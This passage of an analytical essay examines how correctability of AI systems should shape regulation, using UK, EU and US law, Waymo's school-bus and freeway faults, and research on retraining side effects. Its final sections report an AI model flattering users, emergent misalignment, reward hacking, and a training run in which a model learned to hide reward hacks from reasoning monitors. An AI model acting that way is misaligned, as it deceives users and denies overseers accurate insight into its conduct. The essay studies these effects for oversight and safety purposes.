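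The lower entry bar also depends on someone carrying out this duty. Suppose testing would reveal whether the system is good, but a bad system has only an even chance of coming off the road after its first year. The company might dispute the evidence, or the regulator might lack the staff to act on it. If b equals c, the threshold for early release rises from 1/2 to 3/5. If nobody would ever withdraw the system, the threshold is 2/3, the same as if withdrawal were technically impossible.

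A developer who asks for early release because faults will be quick to fix is making a promise, and the regulator should check that the developer can keep it. Before release, the regulator could require the developer to show that it can detect faults, reach every copy of the system, and return the work to people if necessary. This would be a defensible way for correctability to affect the entry requirements, and it would not require the system to outperform people by a wider margin.

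### What correction cannot undo

In the model, an injury prevented in the second year cancels out one caused in the first. But the cyclist whose accident led to a patch is still injured and may not benefit from the safer car. A regulator might give extra weight to injuries caused by a system it chose to release. If it counted each of those injuries twice, the threshold for a system whose quality can be learned only through use would rise from 1/3 back to 1/2.

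Withdrawing a system may also leave the effects of its actions in place. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, warn that a small misreading by an AI agent can change data, alter permissions or start a process that nobody can reverse. Suppose an agent spends its first year granting access to the wrong people, and the resulting harm continues at the same rate after the agent is gone. Switching it off prevents no harm in the second year, so the threshold is the same as for a system that nobody can withdraw. The regulator therefore has to ask whether people can reverse the system's actions as well as change its software.

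Withdrawing a system also becomes harder as people come to depend on it. The hospital's triage nurses take other jobs, new nurses never learn to sort patients without the program, and managers book clinics assuming it will be running. Kasneci and Kasneci argue that organisations can keep human oversight on paper while losing the capacity to examine what the system recommends. Their paper sets out a framework and doesn't measure how often this happens, but the mechanism is plausible. If losing the program would do as much harm as keeping a faulty one, withdrawing it no longer helps. To keep withdrawal useful, the hospital would have to pay for a backup, for instance by having some nurses continue to sort patients by hand.

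### Britain sets the two standards separately

The opening sections of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 set an entry bar by letting the transport secretary authorise a vehicle only if, in at least some places and conditions, it can travel "safely and legally" without anyone controlling or monitoring it. Whether it travels safely depends on the statement of safety principles, which uses the standard of careful and competent human drivers. According to the UK government's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*, this is already the legal benchmark for human drivers.

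When the Department for Transport asked what distinguishes automated vehicles from people, some respondents said that the vehicles can improve continuously by sharing lessons across a fleet. The department also considered principles that would require companies to install software updates and learn from incidents. It left all of this out of the draft because it thought other parts of the regulatory scheme should cover it. In effect, the department treated correctability as a matter for the conditions attached to an authorisation rather than for the standard a car has to meet.

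The Act is much stricter once a vehicle is on the road. The company behind it, called the authorised self-driving entity, has general responsibility for making sure it keeps passing the test. The transport secretary can suspend an authorisation on suspicion while investigating, and can withdraw it without the company's consent if the vehicle has committed a traffic infraction. Since one authorisation can cover every vehicle of a type, one car's offence could in principle take all of them off the road, whereas human drivers don't lose their licences for other drivers' offences.

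A minister is unlikely to use that power over a minor offence. A compliance notice would be more proportionate, and it suits fleet correction well. After one car commits an infraction, the notice can order the company to make similar infractions less likely in all the vehicles it is responsible for. If the company ignores the notice, it can face a penalty that grows daily until it complies. A separate redress notice can require the company to compensate road users, which at least partly addresses the harm that a software fix does not repair.

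The Act also requires ministers to set requirements designed to ensure that the company is of good repute, financially sound, and competent to carry out its continuing duties. A car that drives well enough could therefore fail to gain authorisation because the company can't be trusted to maintain it.

None of this applies yet, because the main part of the Act was still not in force in June 2026. Lightwood (2026) told Parliament in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* that the final principles would come before it in 2027. Both Houses must approve them before ministers can authorise any vehicle under the Act. CMS expects the full scheme in the second half of 2027.

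### The power to update as a source of liability

European law connects correctability to responsibility more directly. The Product Liability Directive (Directive (EU) 2024/2853) treats software as a product. It applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, and member states must bring their own laws into line by the same date (Covington, 2025). An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was at fault.

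A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. The Directive removes that defence for products still within the manufacturer's control if the defect comes from software, an update, or the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. Being able to supply updates counts as control. So a company that can correct its product may be liable for a bad correction or for failing to make a necessary one.

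Another defence covers defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That time includes the whole period in which the manufacturer controls the product, so a company that can still update a product probably can't rely on what was known on the day of sale. The preamble published by the Council of the EU adds that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes.

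None of these rules requires an AI system to be safer than a person. Under the Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that the public is entitled to expect, and the Directive doesn't mention a human baseline. Releasing a better version also doesn't by itself make the old one defective. Without this rule, claimants could use every update as evidence against the version it replaced.

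Courts will have to decide when an update is necessary and when it is merely an improvement. Suppose a driving system has 9 injury crashes per 10 million miles, and an available update would reduce that to 6. A company that delays the update can argue that the system was already as safe as anyone was entitled to expect. A claimant can answer that the public expects a manufacturer to install a safety fix it already has. The claimant's case looks stronger if the update fixes one known fault that causes the 3 extra crashes than if it makes the car slightly better at everything.

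The Directive may also give manufacturers a slight incentive to sell products they can't update. These manufacturers remain liable for defects that existed at the time of sale, but they keep the defence for defects that arise later. A court could reduce that advantage by ruling that people are entitled to expect a car or medical device to receive safety updates.

Only individuals can claim compensation, for injury and for certain losses of property and data. If an AI agent deletes someone's family photographs, the owner may have a claim, but a company that loses its customer database this way must rely on its contract or on other law.

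Europe has also set deadlines for reporting one kind of fault, regardless of how well the product otherwise performs. Since September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report security flaws that attackers are exploiting, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). Manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the flaw and a full notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available.

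### American recalls

U.S. federal law requires little of manufacturers before they release an automated car. They certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, which mostly concern equipment such as brakes and lights. Automated cars don't have to pass a federal driving test, although states can require permits.

The duty after release is much more demanding. A manufacturer that determines a vehicle has a safety defect has five working days to report it to NHTSA, and must then notify owners and provide a free remedy. In a 1975 case about wheels on General Motors trucks, a federal appeals court held that a vehicle has a defect if it suffers a significant number of failures in normal operation. That threshold depends partly on how important the component is to safety, but not on whether the vehicle is safer overall than what its owner would otherwise have driven.

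This is close to the argument, drawn from the model, for releasing a system early and withdrawing it if it proves bad. It has the same weakness. A manufacturer that doesn't look for faults has little to report, so the regulator may not hear of them until people have been hurt.

### Reasonable people and competent professionals

Courts will also have to decide what counts as a careless mistake by an AI system. In *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, Rane (2024) proposes judging AI systems by the reasonable-person test that American law applies to people. Like Britain's careful and competent driver, the reasonable person is better than average. Rane argues that the kind of mistake matters as well as the number, and asks whether a human could understand the mistake, work around it and limit the damage.

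One of Rane's cases is *Vaughan v. Menlove*, decided in England in 1837. Menlove built a haystack near the edge of his land. His neighbour warned him repeatedly that it might catch fire, but he said he would chance it. The haystack caught fire, and the neighbour's cottages burned down. Menlove argued that he had followed his own best judgement, but the court held him to the standard of a reasonable person, without asking how easily he could have learned better. The warnings make the case a good precedent for the duty to correct, since a developer who receives repeated reports of a fault and leaves it in place acts much as Menlove did.

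*AI Malpractice* (Choi, 2024) describes two other proposals, which compare the system with people more directly. Mark Geistfeld suggests that a manufacturer should not be liable if its automated vehicle is at least twice as safe as human drivers. Bryant Walker Smith expects courts to ask whether a human driver, or a comparable automated system, could have done better in the same circumstances.

The two tests can lead to opposite results for the same crash. Suppose a system has 9 injury crashes per 10 million miles, compared with 20 for average drivers, and one of its cars hits someone after driving off while a police officer is still signalling it to stop. Under Geistfeld's test the manufacturer isn't liable, because the system is more than twice as safe as people. Under Smith's it probably is, because almost any human would have waited. If Geistfeld's test were the only rule, a company that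 had reached the required safety level would have little legal reason to fix known faults. Smith's test would preserve that reason, but the manufacturer of a very safe system could keep facing claims as long as the system made any mistakes that people don't.

Choi would judge the developers' work instead. Juries usually hold doctors and lawyers to a customary standard, asking whether they departed from the accepted practices of their profession. Choi thinks this standard suits work that depends on judgement, carries a high risk of bad outcomes and provides an essential service. In 2024, AI didn't yet seem essential enough, so Choi favoured strict liability for now. As society came to rely on AI, courts could move to the customary standard for matters on which experts disagree, and to ordinary reasonable care where they agree.

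If developers are held only to customary practice, one who leaves known faults in place for six months meets the standard as long as developers generally do the same. Judge Learned Hand rejected a similar excuse in 1932, in a case about tugs that lost two coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radios to receive the storm warnings, and few owners supplied them. Hand still held the owners responsible, reasoning that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt an available precaution.

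## How a fleet of driverless cars is corrected

Early release makes sense only if someone can repair or withdraw a system that turns out to be faulty. Waymo's trouble with stopped school buses is a good test of how well this works, because the company, a Texas school district and two federal agencies documented it.

To correct a fleet, the company has to detect that its cars are doing something wrong, diagnose the cause, change the software, test the change, roll it out to every car, and verify on the road that the fault is gone. The argument that AI agents should meet stricter standards because they are easy to correct is mostly about the rollout.

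### A fault that came with an update

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign. Approaching drivers generally have to stop and wait until the lights go off and the sign folds back.

Waymo's cars already had features to keep them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. On 20 August 2025 the company released software that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo wrote, the new predictions sometimes led the software to treat a Waymo car stopped for a school bus as an obstruction. The car then moved off to clear the way while the bus was still loading or unloading.

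So the fault was a regression. The feature for clearing the way already existed, but it caused this behaviour only after the predictions it relied on changed. Most of the fleet received the new software in mid-September. Waymo later estimated that 100% of its 3,067 affected vehicles had the defect.

### Detection and diagnosis

On 22 September a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the stop arm had folded back. Waymo found the event through its own monitoring and later identified it as the first known case. NHTSA learned of the problem from a media report about an incident in Atlanta on the same date. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped beside the bus, then drove around its front, near students who were getting off, and away down its other side. The agency opened an investigation on 17 October. It thought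 similar incidents had very likely happened already, because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

A fault like this is harder to detect than one that causes crashes. A collision leaves an obvious trace in a car's data, but a car that passes a bus without touching anyone may leave nothing that looks like an error, because the software has classified the manoeuvre as correct. Someone has to search for such cases or record them from outside. Austin's school district could record them because it had installed cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Koopman, an engineer who has worked on automated vehicle safety for about 30 years, suspects in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that many more violations went unrecorded in places without such cameras.

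In October, Waymo's engineers investigated why its cars were passing school buses more often. They identified the behaviour and wrote a change to address it. On 30 October, 38 days after the first known event, the company's Field Safety Committee decided to release the change as a hotfix, an urgent update outside the normal release schedule. The new software no longer prioritised clearing the way over staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo did not say whether it had also corrected the predictions that triggered the problem.

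Waymo's diagnosis may have been incomplete. It covers cars that stopped or slowed for a bus and then moved off too soon. Koopman objects that in many of the videos the car never visibly slowed, and the Austin district's transportation director, Kris Hafezizadeh, also reported that some cars did not stop. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, whereas Austin alone had counted 19 violations by 20 November. Not every violation leads to a citation, so the difference doesn't prove a second fault. But if there was one, even a perfect repair of the first would not have fixed it.

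### Rollout and recall

Waymo moved quickly once it had decided on the hotfix. It tested the new software, began installing it on 5 November and had updated every affected car by 17 November. The rollout took twelve days because Waymo updated the cars in stages. This is a sensible precaution when the fault came from an earlier update, since a new mistake would at first affect only part of the fleet.

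The gradual rollout caused trouble with the school district. On 5 November, the day installation began, Waymo wrote to the district that software updates were in place to resolve the issue. The district's lawyers replied two weeks later in Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), which lists five violations since the letter. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Some of the five cars may still have been waiting for the update, but the district had no way of knowing that.

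The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee they would obey the law. Waymo declined. On 24 November, Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked the company in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it had stopped or would stop driving at those times, whether it had an appropriate fix, and whether it planned to file a recall for that fix.

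Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall on 2 December, after reviewing information that included how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. The company filed its report on 10 December, more than three weeks after it had updated the last car, so the recall did not repair any cars. It put the fault and the claimed remedy on the public record, which allowed NHTSA to check them later. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that Waymo has since said it supports further discussion of how recall procedures should apply to software that changes over time.

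### Did the repair work?

In early December, Hafezizadeh lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers. Waymo brought two cars and tested them for four hours. He said there were "another two or three violations" afterwards.

A short test can miss a rare fault. If the updated cars still failed at one school bus in every 500, Waymo would see no failures in 100 test encounters about 82% of the time. A test in a parking lot also leaves out most of the traffic that might lead the software to misjudge whether a car is in the way.

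By mid-January the Austin count had reached 24 violations, five more than about eight weeks earlier. That is roughly 0.6 a week, or about 0.8 excluding two weeks of winter holiday, compared with the 1.5 a week that the district had reported in November. These numbers are small and aren't adjusted for how much the cars were driving, but they are consistent with a repair that reduced violations without ending them.

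One of those January violations had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes what happened. Shortly before 8 a.m. on 12 January, a school bus was picking up students on East Oltorf Street in Austin. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three human-driven vehicles then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent a question to a human remote assistant in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle went past. The assistant answered "No," and the Waymo car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out. A human driver behind the Waymo car did the same.

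Nobody was hurt. The software had correctly kept the car in place until a remote assistant gave it the wrong answer. The November update, which dealt with cars moving off to clear the way, could hardly have prevented that mistake. Waymo could retrain its remote assistants, but only one at a time. It could instead program the cars to ignore a "No" while their own sensors detect flashing red lights. That change would reach the whole fleet, though it might strand a car beside an empty bus whose driver had left the lights on. The safety board has not yet determined the probable cause.

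In November 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query, a procedure for checking whether a recall's remedy was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that the query covered 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished the repair. The agency will also examine what caused the later incidents.

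A query can lead NHTSA to demand a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the repair failed. The agency is also keeping the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Without the dates and the total, "most" is hard to interpret. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the nine weeks before the repair was complete and 30 in the next 27 weeks of school. Then 60% would have come after the repair, even though the weekly rate had halved.

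Waymo responds that it has made significant improvements and has had no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations doesn't prove that its cars have committed no violations, because someone has to record an offence and someone has to issue a ticket. Schools are also closed for much of the summer. Still, if Austin's cameras have kept working and the district has kept ticketing other drivers, several months without a ticket for Waymo would be some evidence of improvement.

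Waymo and NHTSA could both be right. The November 2025 update may have been insufficient, and later changes to the software or to remote assistance may have fixed what remained. The most useful evidence would be the number of violations per thousand encounters with stopped school buses before August 2025, during that autumn, and after each later change. Probably only Waymo has the data to calculate it.

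### Comparing the cars with Austin's drivers

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reported that Waymo believed its November update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. That may not be a high standard, given the five human drivers who passed the bus on East Oltorf Street. But Waymo's recall report gave no rates for its cars or human drivers.

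Koopman made a rough comparison from public figures. Waymo had 24 recorded violations among about 200 cars in Austin, or 12 for every 100 cars, while about 1% of the city's human drivers had been caught. This is unfair to Waymo because a robotaxi drives for much of the day. NHTSA's figures of two million miles a week and about 2,000 vehicles give 1,000 miles per vehicle per week, perhaps four times what a typical private car covers, so adjusting for mileage would shrink the gap from about twelve to one to about three to one. Most of the 24 violations also date from before the update had reached every car. Waymo's cars probably did worse than Austin's drivers that autumn, but the comparison doesn't measure how they have done since.

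Koopman also argues that human drivers are "more trainable than a Waymo robotaxi," citing a report by Austin's school police that about 98% of the people ticketed in the first semester did not get a second ticket. The figure doesn't support this. If only about 1% of drivers get a ticket in a semester, then around 99% of those already ticketed would avoid another one even if the first ticket had no effect on their driving.

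The district's annual totals are better evidence. Hafezizadeh said there were 10,000 to 12,000 illegal passes a year before the district installed its cameras, and a little over 7,000 afterwards. If the district counted them the same way throughout, the cameras and fines cut violations by roughly 30% to 40%. People too can sometimes be corrected in bulk, without individual lessons, when they know that a violation is likely to cost them $300.

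### Keeping cars off the freeway

An automated system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is meant to work. Koopman argues that, early in the series of violations, Waymo should have put stopped school buses outside that domain until it had a proven repair. For example, the cars could have avoided known bus stops at the scheduled times or treated every stopped school bus as though it were loading. Waymo kept its cars driving near school buses, but when they had trouble with closed freeway lanes, it restricted where they could drive.

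In mid-April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into construction zones. According to American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026), the company restricted freeway driving in Phoenix while it worked on a fix. On 18 May, seven of its cars entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the next day Waymo suspended freeway driving everywhere. It began installing new software on 16 June, told NHTSA that every vehicle capable of driverless operation had it by 29 June, and returned the cars to the freeways.

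The repair seemed to hold over the summer, but the cars began entering closed lanes again in October. On 5 November three of them drove into a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and Rivers reports that it briefly drove onto the shoulder. These incidents alone don't show why the problem recurred. The June software may have dealt with only one of the two possible causes Waymo had given for the spring incidents, or a later update may have brought the fault back, as an update had created the school-bus fault.

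On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles called driverless freeway trips an "imminent hazard to public safety." Paoletto (2026) notes in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that it did so despite the corrective actions already in place. The department added a freeway restriction to Waymo's permits for commercial service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), but did not revoke the company's permission to operate. Waymo then also took its cars off freeways in other states.

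Pausing freeway driving was a much narrower measure than withdrawing the fleet. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, reported that Waymo had been using freeways in only five of its 13 operating areas, and even there the cars could still carry passengers on other roads. When Waymo recalled the whole fleet later that month, it used the same restriction as an interim remedy while it worked on a permanent remedy.

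Restricting the cars corrects a problem before anyone understands its cause. A car that stays off the freeway can't enter a closed freeway lane, whatever the fault. Licensing authorities restrict human drivers too, for instance by allowing someone with poor night vision to drive only in daylight.

The restriction also rules out the freeway trips that would have gone well. Some passengers will take longer routes through city streets, and others will travel with a human driver. The restriction also makes a permanent repair harder to verify. Because the California restriction covers driverless testing too, Waymo will presumably have to gather evidence with a person at the wheel, on closed tracks, in simulation, or in other states if it resumes freeway driving there.

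Restricting the cars would have been harder in the case of school buses, which stop on the ordinary streets where robotaxis mostly drive. Austin's demand would have taken the cars off the road for more than eight hours every school day. That might have been too much for a fault that had injured nobody, but Koopman's narrower suggestions offered a middle option that would have disrupted service far less.

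### Where the time went

The dates in the school-bus case show which parts of correction were quick.

| Part of the correction | Measured from | Measured to | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing the fault and writing the change | First known event | Decision to deploy the hotfix | 38 days |
| Validating the change | Decision to deploy | First cars updated | 6 days |
| Copying it to the fleet | First cars updated | Last cars updated | 12 days |
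| Verifying that it worked | Last cars updated | Start of the recall query | 354 days, without an answer |

Copying a repair to every car is as cheap as the argument from cheap correction assumes, but diagnosing the fault costs more because it takes skilled people. They can make mistakes, and a repair based on an incomplete diagnosis goes to every car. A larger fleet helps because rare faults show up sooner, although each occurrence puts someone at risk. A fault that occurs once in a million miles would appear about twice a week in a fleet driving two million miles a week, but only once every five weeks in a fleet a tenth of that size.

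Proving that a repair worked is the slowest step, because it depends on what happens on the road afterwards. Nearly a year after Waymo finished updating its cars, NHTSA was still asking whether the school-bus repair had been adequate. After the freeway repair, three months passed before the next known incidents.

A regulator checking a developer's promise of quick correction should ask how long the developer took to diagnose earlier faults, and how often each fault occurred before and after its repair. The regulator can keep the cars away from the situation they handle badly until the developer shows that the repair worked, and then let them return a few at a time.

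## When retraining breaks or hides something else

Waymo's school-bus fault was a side effect of an update to its cars' predictions. Retraining is especially prone to such side effects because nobody can read a learned system's parameters to see which other behaviours depend on them.

Suppose a self-driving car uses a simple program that adds up points for what it detects and brakes if the total is above 5. It gives 3 points for an object ahead, 3 for movement and 0 for a fluttering outline. A plastic bag blowing across the road scores 6, so the car brakes unnecessarily. The developer retrains the program not to brake for the bag. Ordinary training adjusts the points for every feature present in the example, so it might subtract 0.6 from all three. The bag now scores 2.4 + 2.4 − 0.6 = 4.2, and the car drives on. But a dog running into the road has no fluttering outline, so its score drops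 from 6 to 4.8, and the car no longer brakes for the dog either.

If the developer had also trained the program on the dog, training would mostly have changed the number for the fluttering outline. A real system has millions or billions of such numbers, and its developer has to guess which of countless other situations to include.

### Counting what an update breaks

When a developer tests two versions of a system on the same cases, a negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse.

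| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 870 | 30 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

Suppose an update raises accuracy on 1,000 questions from 90% to 92% by fixing 50 errors and creating 30. The new version makes 80 errors, including 30 that the old version didn't make. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026), a study of language models, defines the negative flip rate as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version gets wrong. In this example, the rate is 30 out of 900, or 3.3%.

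An update could do more harm than good even if it improves accuracy. If it fixes 50 errors that cost $100 each but creates 30 that cost $200 each, it saves $5,000 and adds $6,000 in new costs.

Negative flips are also a problem for people who have learned when to distrust the old version. Suppose all 100 of its errors were on blurred scans, and a doctor always checked those by hand and got them right, so together the doctor and the system made no errors. After the update, the doctor still checks the blurred scans, but the 30 new errors are on sharp ones, where the doctor has learned to trust the system. The system alone is now right 2% more of the time overall, but the doctor and system together are right 3% less.

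Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested this effect in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019). Participants completed 150 rounds of a task with advice from a program that was right 80% of the time. Halfway through, the researchers replaced it with a version that was right 85% of the time. Participants did better if the new version's errors were compatible with what they had learned about the old one. If it made errors in new places, they did worse than before until they adjusted, despite the better advice. The task was simple enough for people to learn the program's weak spots within 75 rounds. Users of a large language model may never learn its weak spots so well. If so, they have less to lose from an update, but they may also take longer to notice that something has changed.

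The same researchers simulated updates in three high-stakes fields and found that training on more data could make a program more accurate but surprisingly incompatible with its predecessor. They proposed changing the training objective so that developers could trade some accuracy for compatibility. Yan and colleagues applied a similar idea to image recognition in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020). Many new models have about the same error rate but make different errors, so a developer can look for one that makes few errors on examples the old model got right. Their method adds a penalty when the new model's outputs move away from a chosen target, such as the old model's outputs, and can give more weight to examples the old model got right.

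Developers can't find every negative flip by rechecking borderline cases. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) notes that flips also affect images the old model classified with high confidence, and that they are most likely when developers add new categories. For language models, the 2026 study found no signal that worked universally for detecting, as the model answers, which answers an update has spoiled. To learn what an update broke, developers have to run both versions on the same cases and compare the results.

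### Some training methods forget less

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new. Researchers have studied it since the 1980s. Recent work on language models suggests that how much they forget depends heavily on how developers retrain them.

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies answers and trains the model to reproduce them. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods by training models on one task at a time, then measuring the change in accuracy on that task and the average change on others. The other tasks included mathematics problems and two sets of safety tests. The table gives the results for two models, in percentage points.

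| Model and training task | Supervised: trained task | Supervised: other tasks | Reinforcement: trained task | Reinforcement: other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | +25.2 | −27.8 | +18.4 | −3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | +11.1 | −38.5 | +14.6 | +0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic puzzles | +25.5 | −36.4 | +60.4 | +0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, following instructions | +24.2 | −5.6 | +17.0 | −0.2 |
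| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | +9.4 | −14.6 | +8.4 | −0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic puzzles | +10.4 | −29.2 | +29.2 | +0.3 |

In the worst result, supervised training improved Llama's general knowledge by 11 points but lowered its scores elsewhere by more than 38. Reinforcement learning produced a slightly larger gain with no average loss. But these figures are averages, and a change of +0.2 can still include many answers that went from right to wrong if enough others went from wrong to right.

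Chen and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the source of the answers. Reinforcement learning trains the model on answers it already tends to give, so it can adjust the model without pulling it towards someone else's way of answering. Supervised training on the model's own answers also caused much less forgetting when the researchers generated new answers before each pass through the training material, but not when they generated them only once, at the start.

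Even correct examples can cause forgetting. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows this mathematically for a simple classifier. Supervised training fits the incidental style of the examples as well as their content, and fitting the style can change where the classifier separates right answers from wrong ones.

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proposes a warning sign that developers could monitor during retraining. The researchers trained a small language model on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. Among models that performed equally well on the new task, those whose outputs on that task had moved further from the original model's forgot more. The researchers measured this distance with KL divergence, a standard way to quantify how much two probability distributions differ. The distance accounted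 for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a toy image task and 71% in the language-model experiments. In the toy task, training on supervised examples designed to minimize this distance caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

A developer can measure this distance without testing every old ability, which makes it attractive as an early warning. But Chen and colleagues found that it didn't always predict forgetting in their experiments, so it can't replace testing.

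Developers can also mix older material into the new training. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) does this with the model's own outputs. Without replay, training one 7-billion-parameter model on a series of tasks lowered its scores on earlier tasks by an average of 13.9 points. A replay budget of 10% reduced the drop to 0.65 points, and a budget of 1% reduced it to 2.3.

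The models in these language experiments had no more than about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers), so the figures may not apply to the largest commercial systems. Still, the results make it harder for a developer to treat forgetting as bad luck, because choosing a damaging method is a failure of care if a less damaging one would have made the same correction.

### The update that made ChatGPT flatter people

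In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, days after releasing it. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said the update had made the model too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

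OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including better use of feedback, memory and recent information. One of them added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The ratings stood in for answer quality, much as cost stood in for sickness in the health-care algorithm, but people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one.

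Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no test specifically for sycophancy. OpenAI had to weigh the testers' concerns against the favourable results, and it released the update.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see something was wrong. That night it reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday it began returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

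OpenAI's rollback was far quicker than Waymo's school-bus correction, partly because OpenAI already had a good earlier version and didn't need to write a repair. Being able to copy a model easily helped OpenAI restore that version, but it had also let the fault spread to ChatGPT's users in about a day.

### When narrow training has broad effects

OpenAI was changing how its model answered people, so it had some reason to look for problems there. Retraining can also damage behaviour very different from what the developer meant to change.

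In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. On selected questions unrelated to code, the retrained model gave harmful or malicious answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment. It didn't appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer-security class, even though the code was the same. So the effect depended on what the examples implied about the assistant's conduct as well as on the code.

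The damage is broad but uneven. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a training schedule that would teach a model the narrow task equally well with less misalignment elsewhere, but found no strong alternative. They also found that training changed the model's internal activity in considerably overlapping ways on the training examples and on unrelated test questions, which fits the idea that both depend on shared numbers within the model. The model's activity before the narrow training helped to predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards, and developers might eventually use such predictions to decide where to test.

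Developers can accidentally reward bad conduct when they correct a system, even though none would deliberately train it to write insecure code in secret. This can happen through reward hacking, in which the system gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task properly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites experiments in which training on obvious reward hacking increased bad behaviour on unrelated prompts. Developers can partly reduce this spread by telling the model during training that the hack is acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting.

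### Penalties that hide the fault

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. If developers also penalise those signs, training can remove them without removing the misbehaviour.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning too. Over the course of training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4% (Google, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026).

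The 61% measures wording, so it doesn't mean that the model discussed 61% fewer hacks. Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start, 11 silent and 89 discussed. If hacks rose by 26%, there would be 126 at the end, with about 46 silent and 80 discussed. Silent hacks would then have quadrupled, while discussed hacks fell by only about a tenth. A developer who tracked only the wording would have seen a large improvement, even though the model was getting worse.

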